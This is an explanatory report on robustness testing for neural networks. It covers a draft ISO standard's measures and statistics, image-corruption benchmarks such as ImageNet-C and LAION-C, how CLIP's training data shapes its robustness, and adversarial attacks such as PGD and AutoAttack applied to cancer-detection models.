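Separability measures estimate the smallest perturbation that could change a network's decision. Suppose the network's score for "normal" is 0.6 higher than its score for "abnormal", and this lead can shrink by at most 0.2 for each unit of perturbation. Then no perturbation smaller than three units can reverse the decision. Testers estimate the 0.2 figure by sampling many inputs near the original and extrapolating from the steepest changes they find, so the three-unit limit is also an estimate.

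Curvature measures assume that real data occupy a small, smooth part of all possible inputs, much as towns lie on the surface of the Earth and not throughout its volume. The network maps this surface to a surface of outputs. If the output surface is simple and gently curved, changes to the input should have less effect. This argument holds only where the data have such a structure.

ISO recommends using the separability and curvature measures to compare networks rather than to assess them in absolute terms. A company could use them to choose between two designs for its heart-trace network, but neither measure has a threshold for deciding whether the better design is good enough for a hospital.

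### Three types of test data

Statistical tests often use data to represent a perturbation that engineers would describe mathematically in a formal proof. If the dataset is poor, testers may measure something other than what they intended. The draft distinguishes three types.

A common dataset is a single collection that represents a domain, such as ordinary heart traces from hospital wards. Testers use it when software will apply the perturbation.

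Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs, each with a normal and an abnormal version of the same item. The two versions should differ only in the feature under test. For the speech recogniser, a pair could be a clean recording of a sentence and the same recording with traffic noise added. If the recogniser gets only the clean version right, the noise probably caused the error.

Set-level contrastive data consist of two collections, such as recordings of speakers in Germany and of speakers in Austria. The collections may differ in size and source, but the main difference between them has to be the feature under test, which is hard to ensure. If the Austrian speakers are also older or have worse telephones, a performance drop could come from age or telephone quality. Recording each speaker in both varieties of German would avoid this problem, but few people can say the same sentence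 naturally in both.

Testers can select existing items, create new ones, search a collection for natural pairs or transform the items they have. They must document and justify their method. Transforming items takes the least effort, but an artificial perturbation may not resemble the real one. For example, mains electricity runs at 50 hertz in Europe and 60 hertz in North America, so a company that adds 50-hertz noise to its traces learns little about interference in a Chicago hospital.

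### Sampling error in a measured drop

ISO names power-line noise in heart traces as one realistic perturbation. Suppose the company tests its network on 1,000 traces, each from a different patient, then adds such noise to every trace and retests the network. It has set a threshold of 4 percentage points for the drop in accuracy.

| | Right with noise | Wrong with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
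| Right when clean | 895 | 45 | 940 |
| Wrong when clean | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 94 percent to 90.5 percent, a drop of 3.5 points. Noise makes 45 correct answers wrong and happens to correct 10 others, probably borderline cases that it moves to the correct side of the decision boundary. The drop is the net increase of 35 errors divided by the number of traces.

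Another 1,000 patients would give a slightly different result. The usual formula for paired data gives the likely size of this sampling error, where b is the number of answers that turn wrong, c the number that turn right and n the number of traces:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(55 − 1.225) / 1,000 ≈ 0.73 percentage points

A 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 2.1 to 4.9 points. If the company repeated the experiment many times, about 95 percent of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true drop.

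The measured drop of 3.5 points is below the 4-point threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it. The network passes under the draft's rule, which compares the measured drop with the threshold and makes no allowance for sampling error. A hospital that wanted good evidence that the true drop was below 4 points would reject the same result. A network whose true drop was exactly 4 points would pass under the draft's rule about half the time.

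The rule also gives companies little reason to collect more data. With only 100 traces and similar error rates, the interval would run from about −1 to 8 points, and a measured drop of 3.5 points would still pass. The company would need about 8,300 traces to bring the upper end down to 4 points at the same rates. ISO's overview in Part 1 describes statistical methods as helping to ensure a certain level of confidence in the results, so it is odd that the draft of Part 3 sets no such level. The draft mentions confidence intervals only in an example about retraining a model on resampled data.

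The type of dataset also affects the interval. If the 940 and 905 correct answers came from two separate groups of 1,000 patients, the interval would widen to about 1.2 to 5.8 points, because differences between the patients would add to the error. The company would then need nearly 22,000 traces in each group to bring the upper end down to 4 points. Paired data require far fewer traces, but the formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 1,000 traces came from 100 patients with ten traces each, the real uncertainty would probably be larger than the formula gives.

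A good interval doesn't help much if accuracy is the wrong metric. Suppose 100 of the traces show a dangerous heart rhythm, and the noise makes the network miss 30 that it caught before while correcting none. Accuracy still falls by 3.5 points, but recall for the dangerous rhythm falls by 30 points. The draft requires metrics that suit the task and refers to other standards for choosing them. One of these, ISO/IEC 4213 on measuring performance in classification and similar tasks, is under revision, and the vote on the new version ran until 20 October 2026. ISO lists another, on evaluating language systems, as a committee draft, an earlier stage than Part 3 has reached.

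### Fixed steps and open numbers

The draft standardises the order of work and the records a company must keep, but the company chooses the values in those records.

| Choice | What the draft requires | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay stable | A documented metric that suits the task | Which metric |
| Change | Separate tests of each perturbation where possible, and tests of combinations | Which perturbations and combinations |
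| Range | A documented intended domain | Its limits, and how strong each perturbation gets |
| Threshold | A justified value, set before the test | The value |
| Evidence | Documented data that represent the domain | The number of examples and any allowance for sampling error |
| Repetition | Regular tests against the same thresholds | How often |

The document covers only neural networks. Many banks and insurers use other kinds of model, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the AI Act's robustness duty also applies to high-risk systems built on these models. A bank could still test a decision tree in the same way, because measuring a performance drop or a failure rate only requires running the model and looking at its answers. According to ISO's overview in Part 1, its workflow can suit other techniques. Monte Carlo dropout is an exception,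 since it works by switching off parts of a network. However, the bank could not claim to conform to a standard written for another type of model.

The missing numbers are a more serious limitation, but ISO has good reasons to leave them out. A drop of 4 points may be harmless in a fitness watch and unacceptable in an intensive care alarm. A figure for accuracy on heart traces also has no obvious equivalent for a speech recogniser. If a committee fixed the threshold but not the strength of the noise, a company could pass by adding less noise. If it fixed both, the standard would apply only to a particular use, such as heart monitoring, and the committee would need specialists in that field to write it.

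Two suppliers with very different thresholds could both conform, as they could under the AI Act, so buyers would have to compare products themselves. A hospital that wants to know which of two products is more robust would have to test both on the same traces with the same noise. The draft does require suppliers to base a threshold on the task, the context, existing knowledge and good practice, so an auditor could challenge a careless figure. But where no good practice exists yet, a supplier could defend almost any figure.

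## Image classifiers trained on web data: one test, different training sets

Giving two products the same robustness test, as a hospital could do with two heart-trace networks, can produce a misleading comparison if the products learned from different data. The test may use a perturbation that appeared in only one product's training data. Some of the clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. Researchers designed the usual robustness tests around one training set of about 1.3 million photographs, and later gave the same tests to models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web.

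These researchers call data "out-of-distribution" when they differ from a model's training data. The ISO draft uses the intended domain as the boundary instead. For example, a blurred holiday photograph is well within the intended domain of a phone app but out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on sharp ones.

### ImageNet-C

ImageNet's training set contains 1.3 million photographs that people sorted into 1,000 kinds of object. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs from outside this training set that were damaged by software. There are 15 types of damage, including noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as heavy compression. Each type has five strengths, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions.

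To score a model on one type of damage, testers add up its error rates at the five strengths and divide by the total for AlexNet, an early neural network:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

E is the model's error rate at each strength and A is AlexNet's. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the fact that some types of damage, such as fog, hide more of the object than others. The final score is the average over all 15 types, written as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 and ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7. But ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on undamaged photographs, 23.9 percent against AlexNet's 43.5 percent. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted those errors first, to measure only the errors that the damage added, robustness seemed to have declined from AlexNet to the ResNet networks.

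"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" discourages researchers from training on the 15 types of image damage in its test, and recommends that those who do so disclose it. A network trained on one type of blur often still fails on others, so a good score after such training is weak evidence of how the network would handle new types of damage.

This rule was easy to follow with ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly clear. It means much less for LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures that software gathered from the web. Many of them are grainy, blurred, foggy or badly compressed, so a model trained on LAION has unintentionally been trained on the kinds of flaws used in the test.

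### LAION-C

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) is a replacement test that uses six distortions, each at five strengths, so artificial that few web pictures should contain them. It has more than 130,000 pictures in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. The team evaluated 58 vision models and also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

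The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G is a large model with the highest overall score among those with published breakdowns. This ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Best person | Average person | EVA-G | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small pictures of similar colour | 58.0 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 28.0 |
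| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short, bent strokes | 55.3 | 43.6 | 53.6 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 78.7 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4 | 53.1 | 97.2 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, squares and stars | 40.4 | 34.3 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other pictures | 35.7 | 29.1 | 53.4 | 7.0 |
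| Overall | | 55.2 | 47.0 | 67.5 | 19.9 |

Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1 and 50.2 percent. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, by contrast, the models' scores levelled off, and average accuracy stayed close to or above 60 percent. Among 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the two tests ranked roughly one pair in six in opposite order (Kendall's tau was 0.66). A buyer who relied on ImageNet-C would therefore sometimes pick the model that performs worse on unfamiliar distortions.

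A few years earlier, people had easily beaten the models on tests of this kind. The new comparison is limited because each person saw only two of the six distortions, so only about six people took each one. The models also seem to succeed in a different way from people. Agreement between their mistakes and people's stayed below about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify heavily covered objects from small parts of the background, which would fail if a boat appeared in a car park.

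To check whether LAION-C is less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C, the team measured the distance between each test and the LAION data with a standard metric called FID. A neural network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the average and spread of these lists in two collections. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but no FID value marks where data become unfamiliar. FID also compares whole collections, so it can miss a small group of familiar pictures. If one LAION picture in 10,000 were a mosaic, the distance would hardly change, yet a model would have 40,000 mosaics to learn from.

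The lower scores are more ambiguous evidence, because a picture can also be hard to recognise when the distortion hides most of the object. At full strength, the geometric shapes cover 93 percent of the object. To test how much information remained, the team gave one LAION-trained model extra training on 336,000 distorted pictures. Its accuracy on the strongest vertical lines rose from 19 to 90 percent, so most of those pictures were recognisable and the model had only lacked training on such pictures. On the strongest mosaics, its accuracy rose from 15 to 48 percent, and some of those pictures may be impossible to recognise.

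EVA-G's developers first trained it on a different collection of 30 million pictures, so the distance from LAION does not apply to it directly. They also trained it to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which Li and colleagues suggest may help with stickers and shapes. A distortion that is absent from the training pictures can therefore still resemble something in the training procedure.

### Effective robustness

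A model's accuracy under a distribution shift partly reflects how good the model is in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. The first model's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent, and the second's falls from 90 to 76 percent. The second is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but its accuracy has fallen by almost three times as much.

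They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, and found that accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy under many natural shifts very well. A natural shift here means real, unedited pictures from another source, such as sketches or a fresh collection of photographs. Effective robustness is what remains after the prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂(f) is its accuracy under the shift, and β is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard score achieve under that shift. A later experiment provides a worked number. A model trained on web pictures got 68.3 percent right on the standard ImageNet test. ImageNet models with that score get roughly 14 percent right on ImageNet-Sketch, a test made of black-and-white sketches. The web model got 44.8 percent, so its effective robustness was about 31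 percentage points.

The same model's accuracy dropped 23.5 points between the two tests. The ISO draft measures robustness by this performance drop, so the model would fail any threshold below 23.5 points, even though it did three times as well as its peers. Effective robustness is useful for finding better training methods, but a customer who needs sketches identified correctly would still get the wrong answer from this model more than half the time.

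Training can give a model high effective robustness and still make it perform worse. Models trained to resist adversarial examples averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness in a test that used the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But for one common network design, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore argue that a method should raise both effective robustness and accuracy under the shift.

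They also found that robustness to software-generated image corruptions, as in ImageNet-C, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Only training on more varied data helped across several natural shifts. Quantity alone was not enough, since one model trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

### Why CLIP recognises sketches

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, was the first well-known model with very high effective robustness. OpenAI trained it to match 400 million web pictures to their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. On a fresh set of ImageNet-style photographs, most ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP lost about six.

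*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of pictures, the choice of pictures, the captions, the phrases used for classification, and the training objective that pulls matching pictures and captions together. Earlier work had ruled out the number of pictures, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness.

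To test whether the captions explained CLIP's robustness, the team recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on the photographs with this text and others on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both groups were equally robust, and neither came close to CLIP. The team then used 15 million other Flickr pictures on which CLIP training does produce robustness. A model that learned first from the pictures alone, and then from labels found by simple word matching, got 18.8 percent right on average under distribution shift, against 19.9 percent for CLIP. Changing the phrases or using similar objectives on ImageNet didn't explain the gains either. The remaining explanation was the choice of pictures, though the experiments didn't show which property of the pictures mattered.

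Near-copies of the test pictures in the training data could explain high effective robustness. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1 percent of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04 percent had them in ImageNet's own training set. They removed every LAION picture that was more similar to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet training picture was, 8.3 million of 201 million in all. After retraining, accuracy on sketches fell by only 5.4 points. The worked number above comes from this retrained model, so its effective robustness stayed high without the near-copies.

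A year later, an overlapping team removed whole visual styles from the training data in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous cases. They used most of these to train a classifier to sort other LAION pictures, and kept 57 million that were almost certainly photographs. CLIP trained on these was as good as before on photographs but classified less than half as many renditions correctly.

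In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) added styles back to the training data in controlled mixtures. The accuracies below can be compared only with others from the same year, because the models and tests differ between years.

| Year | Training pictures | Tested on | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LAION and ImageNet, 201 million | Sketches | 50.2% |
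| 2023 | The same without those closest to the test | Sketches | 44.8% |
| 2024 | Random LAION sample, 57 million | Renditions | 39.6% |
| 2024 | Photographs only, 57 million | Renditions | 17.8% |
| 2024 | Photographs with 13 million swapped for renditions | Renditions | 40.8% |
| 2025 | Almost only photographs | Sketches | 19.5% |
| 2025 | Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | Sketches | 30.1% |
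| 2025 | All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | Sketches | 44.3% |

The 2023 and 2024 experiments seem to contradict each other because they removed different things from the training data. The 2023 experiments removed only pictures that were too close to a test picture, so other sketches could stay. The 2024 team found that after the 2023 removal of near-copies for all six tests, at least 6.4 percent of the remaining pictures, or more than 11 million, were renditions. CLIP apparently does not need near-copies of the test pictures, but it performs much worse when the whole style is missing from its training data.

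The photographs-only set also lacked ambiguous pictures, and their absence could have caused part of the drop in accuracy. It is unlikely to be the main reason, because replacing 13 million photographs with clear renditions was enough to restore the accuracy. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so there is no sign in this range that size alone removes the problem. Modern models learn from far more pictures, so the result may not apply to them exactly.

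The 2025 figures show that unfamiliarity is a matter of degree. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles closed 10.6 points of the 24.8-point accuracy gap between training on photographs and training on everything, without any sketches from the test's own style collection. Kempf and colleagues also found that adding sketches of only some of the possible answers lowered accuracy on the others from 30.1 to 28.1 percent, probably because the model learned to associate sketches with the objects it had seen sketched. When they added sketches of unrelated objects instead, accuracy rose to 36.9 percent. An assessor who knows only that a training set includes sketches therefore can't tell whether they helped.

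### Correcting for different training data

Effective robustness depends on which test counts as standard. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on the 15 million Flickr pictures. The Flickr models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ranking reversed when the test was drawn from the Flickr pictures. A model scores lower on a standard test that doesn't match its training data, so the formula predicts low accuracy under the shift, and ordinary performance then looks like robustness.

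Their correction predicts accuracy under the shift from two standard tests, one for each training set:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are the model's accuracies on the two tests, and w₁, w₂ and b come from fitting the formula to about 100 models. The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and expit turns the result back into an accuracy. On the logit scale, a rise from 50 to 60 percent is about the same size as one from 90 to 93 percent, because both multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5.

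For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, the average effective robustness over four tests fell from 22.6 to 1.3 points. It fell from 38.9 to −1.3 on sketches and from 39.8 to 7.5 on ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions. Despite the small average, these models still did clearly better than predicted on ImageNet-R.

The uncorrected accuracy is the relevant figure for a museum that wants to catalogue its drawings with CLIP, because the correction doesn't change how well CLIP recognises sketches. The corrected accuracy is more useful for judging whether CLIP would also handle kinds of images missing from its training data, such as thermal images. It gives little reason to expect that CLIP handles unfamiliar kinds of images well in general.

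Shi and colleagues need to know the training data of every model they compare, and they need enough models to fit the formula. They also assume that the two training sets resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted test set. An assessor with one commercial product and no access to its training data cannot apply the method.

### The domain adaptation bound

A theorem offers a more general link between training data and performance elsewhere. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that learned from one group's email (the source, S) and now serves a new user (the target, T). For every filter h in the set H of filters that the training procedure could choose,

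ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

The left side is the filter's error rate on the new user's email, and ε_S(h) is its error rate on the group's. Two filters in H may disagree with each other at different rates on the group's email and the user's, and d is twice the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single filter in H can achieve. It is large if the user wants the newsletters that everyone else calls spam, since no one filter can then suit both. If the filter errs on 3 percent of the group's email, half of d is 10 percentage points and λ is 4 percentage points, the filter will err on at most 17 percent of the new user's email.

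Few assessors could supply these numbers in practice. Estimating λ requires correctly labelled email from the new user, and an assessor with enough of it can measure the error directly. An assessor can estimate d from unlabelled email by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. But finding the best such classifier is usually computationally intractable, and a less accurate one may underestimate d.

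Working from samples also adds a term for sampling error:

4 √((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of unlabelled emails from each source, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of examples that its filters can label in every possible combination. For a very simple set of filters with v = 10, 10,000 emails from each source and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 57 percentage points. The VC dimension of a large neural network is far higher.

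Even with unlimited data, the bound can be too pessimistic to use. Suppose a model decides whether a picture shows a dog, a tenth of its training pictures are drawings, and its users give it only drawings. If two classifiers in H agree on photographs and disagree on drawings, they disagree on 10 percent of the training pictures and 100 percent of the users' pictures, so half of d is at least 90 points. The bound then allows an error rate of 90 percent, worse than tossing a coin, even if the model has learned from millions of drawings of dogs. The bound depends on the proportions of each kind of data, but the CLIP experiments suggest that a modest share of a style can be enough for a model to learn it.

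The λ term still matters in practice because unlabelled data from a new setting can show that the inputs look different, but not that the right answers have changed.

### What an assessor needs to know about the training data

How much the training data matters depends on what the test is for. If blur is the only fault a factory's camera produces, training on blurred pictures is a sensible remedy, and the factory needs to know the model's accuracy on them. If the blur test is meant to represent unforeseen faults, the same training makes the result much less informative. An assessor should therefore state whether a test represents an expected condition or an unforeseen one, and ask about training data mainly in the second case.

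The assessor needs to know where and when the developer collected the pictures, for both initial training and any later fine-tuning, and roughly how common the relevant styles and conditions are. The combinations matter too, as the sketches of the wrong objects showed. A list of dataset names would not provide this information. Developers should also describe any software that cropped, blurred or covered pictures during training. Li and colleagues point to earlier evidence that some methods improved scores on ImageNet-C only because they resembled its types of damage.

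Many developers keep their training data secret, which makes it hard to check whether the data overlaps with the test. The same difficulty arises with language models when test questions leak into their training text. A developer can still answer specific questions without handing over the data. The assessor could supply the test pictures and have the developer search for near-copies, then run a style classifier over the training set and report the share of each style. The classifier is necessary because the 2023 removal of near-copies left millions of renditions in the training data. Someone independent would have to supervise both steps, since the developer has an interest in finding few near-copies or renditions.

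Without the developer's cooperation, an assessor can collect new pictures after the model's training has ended, or invent new distortions and keep them private. LAION-C is public, so later web collections may include its pictures, and it will then have the same weakness as ImageNet-C. Measuring how far a test is from a public collection such as LAION can help an assessor choose distortions, but it gives only a guess about what a secret collection contains.

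If none of this is possible, a high score on a public test is good evidence of robustness only to the conditions in that test. A low score is easier to interpret, because a model that fails on blurred pictures is unsuitable for them whether or not it was trained on them.

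## Cancer detection from tissue slides: how the type of model changes the test

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope. Laboratories can also scan these slides and have a model classify the images. To test whether altered images could fool such a model, an assessor needs to know about the model as well as its training data. Attacks exploit the model's calculations, so a test that suits one type of model can be useless for another.

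### The 2022 kidney cancer study

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared two types of neural network, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Most pathology models at the time were convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image to pick out edges and textures. The newer vision transformers cut an image into square patches and calculate how much each patch should influence the interpretation of the others.

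The team trained both types of model to tell three subtypes of kidney cancer apart, using slides from 897 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection, and tested them on slides from 249 patients in Aachen, Germany. The team then altered the test images with six kinds of attack, mainly projected gradient descent (PGD), at three strengths. An attack's strength is the most it may change any pixel value. The table gives the AUC, which is roughly the chance that a model scores a random case of a subtype above a random case of another. Guessing gives 0.5.

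| Model | No attack | Strength 0.00025 | Strength 0.00075 | Strength 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Convolutional network, adversarial training | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer, adversarial training | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

With ordinary training, the convolutional network did worse than guessing under the strongest of these attacks, while the transformer still worked fairly well. On a second task, telling two types of stomach cancer apart, the same attack lowered the convolutional network's AUC from 0.782 to 0.000, which means the network ranked the two types in the wrong order in practically every comparison.

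Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that pathology products should rely on transformers. Their results for adversarial training, in which a model also learns from attacked images, weaken that advice. After this training, the convolutional network had the higher AUC at every attack strength. However, the strongest PGD attack changed the transformer's prediction on 3.8 percent of sampled image tiles, compared with 6.7 percent for the convolutional network.

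The attacks were also extremely weak. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a change of 0.0015 is about 0.4 of one brightness step in an ordinary image file with 256 levels, so saving the attacked image in such a file would round the change away. A doctor who looked at three tiles began to notice the noise only at more than 80 times this strength. When the team raised the strength to 0.1, PGD changed the answer on 64 percent of tiles for the convolutional network and 61 percent for the transformer, so most of the difference between the two types disappeared.

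### Projected gradient descent as a measurement

PGD searches for the most harmful change within a fixed limit. It starts from the original image and repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and y is the correct answer. J is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇J gives, for every pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same small amount, α. The clip function then limits each pixel's total change from its original value to the permitted strength, ε. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still gets right after the last step.

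An attack that stops too early makes a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a simple model has two inputs with weights 3 and 4, and reports a tumour if its score is above zero. One patient has a score of 2. If each step of the attack changes each input by α = 0.01, it lowers the score by 0.07, so the score is still 1.3 after ten steps. A tester who allowed changes of up to 0.3 per input but stopped after ten steps would record that the model withstood the attack, even though the diagnosis would have changed at step 29.

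The same thing happens with large networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) attacked a convolutional network adversarially trained on ordinary photographs. Its robust accuracy was 38.7 percent against five steps of PGD, 32.3 percent against 100 steps, and 26.4 percent against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

Extra steps don't help when the gradient gives no useful direction. For example, if a program rounds its inputs before classifying them, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero and PGD stays where it started, even though a slightly larger change might reverse the answer. Random elements in a model can also mislead the search. The resulting error can be large. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4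 percent. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5 percent, and a gradient-free search from 30 random starting points reduced it to 7.4 percent.

### Exact answers, upper limits and lower limits

For a linear model, nobody needs to run an attack. The smallest change that brings the score to zero, measured as a straight-line distance, is the score divided by the length of the list of weights:

2 / √(3² + 4²) = 2/5 = 0.4

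If the limit applies to each input separately, as it does in the PGD example, the answer is 2 / (3 + 4), or about 0.29. Both figures are exact, and an assessor can calculate them for every patient in a dataset.

Decision trees need a different method because a tree's output stays constant until an input crosses one of its thresholds. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which makes PGD useless. But a tree has a limited number of thresholds. If it classifies a patient by whether a blood value exceeds 0.50 and the patient's value is 0.47, a rise of just over 0.03 changes the branch. For an ensemble, which combines the outputs of many trees, an exact solver can search the possible combinations of branches for the smallest harmful change. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of trees, so the search can take too long for a large ensemble.

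For neural networks, calculating robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, even with a single layer, so assessors usually have to estimate upper and lower limits instead. Suppose a network classifies 100 slides and an attack finds permitted changes that cause errors on 40 of them. Its robust accuracy is then at most 60 percent, because a better attack might succeed on more. If a proof method, such as those used for small networks in aircraft collision avoidance, shows that no permitted change can cause an error on 35 slides, robust accuracy is at least 35 percent. The true figure could be anywhere between the two. Croce and colleagues measure only the upper limit because the lower one is often far too low, especially for networks that developers did not train to make such proofs easier.

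The test also depends on the tester's access to the model. A hospital that buys a finished product usually cannot obtain its gradients. It can send the product many altered images and record the outputs, or create an attack on a similar model and hope that it also works on the product. Both methods can find failures, but finding none is weaker evidence of robustness than it would be with full access. A regulator that wants comparable results therefore has to specify the tester's access as well as the attack.

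### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack leaves the tester fewer choices to get wrong. It runs four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, the third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth alters square areas at random without using gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, and an image counts toward robust accuracy only if all four fail. If the fourth attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, the software warns that the gradients may be misleading and that the tester should design an attack specifically for this model.

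RobustBench is a public ranking of models that uses AutoAttack. It fixes the datasets and the permitted attack strength, such as a change of up to 8/255 per pixel for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. It assumes the attacker knows everything about the model.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 models in its rankings for adversarial attacks. The best model under the CIFAR-10 limit had a robust accuracy of 75.3 percent, up from 66.6 percent for the leader in March 2021. The best ImageNet model had a robust accuracy of 62.1 percent. It classified 78.8 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 91.0 percent for the best ordinary model. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. The robust ImageNet models lost an average of 8.5 percentage points compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The newest entry in the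 rankings dates from 2024, so the rankings may not reflect later progress.

RobustBench's rankings exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, such as decision trees, as well as models with random outputs and those that solve an optimisation problem for every input. Croce and colleagues excluded them because they knew of no standard attack that would test such models reliably. The adversarial rankings also leave out visible patches and many other changes that an attacker could make, and the benchmark's images show everyday objects, not tissue. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in actual use.

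The fixed strengths are also unsuitable for comparing ordinary models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack brought nearly all models without adversarial training below 10 percent accuracy. A hospital choosing between two such models would learn that both fail, but not which one is more robust.

Testing a perturbation at several strengths gives more information than testing it at one. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested eleven perturbations of tissue images this way, including noise, stain changes and rotation. They searched for the most harmful version of each at every strength, then averaged the AUC over all strengths. Pixel noise, brightness changes and compression were the most damaging, with average AUCs of about 0.4 to 0.6, while blur, rotation, cropping and zoom gave about 0.8 to 1.0. These averages still depend on the maximum strength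 tested.

### Transformers and convolutional networks in other tests

Other experiments only partly confirm the advantage that transformers had in the kidney study. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports robust accuracy on ordinary photographs for models trained without adversarial examples. The figures below are for one model of each type under PGD attack.

| Largest change per pixel | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
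|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28.2% | 48.9% |
| 0.003 | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| 0.005 | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The transformer was much better against the weakest attack, but both models were practically useless at an attack strength of 0.01. The paper attributes the transformer's early advantage to convolutional networks relying more on thin lines and edges, which faint noise can disturb. The transformer lost this advantage when the attack could change only broader patterns. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the transformer had first learned from 14 million pictures and this convolutional network had not. However, another convolutional network that had learned from 940 million pictures did no better.

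Bai and colleagues tried to separate the effect of model type from the effect of training. They gave a convolutional network and a transformer, similar in size and in accuracy on unaltered images, the same kind of adversarial training. The transformer was more robust at first. They then replaced the convolutional network's activation function, the small formula each unit applies to its input, with the transformer's. Accuracy under AutoAttack became 35.51 percent for the convolutional network and 35.50 percent for the transformer. Transformers still did better on unusual or damaged photographs that nobody had altered to fool a particular model.

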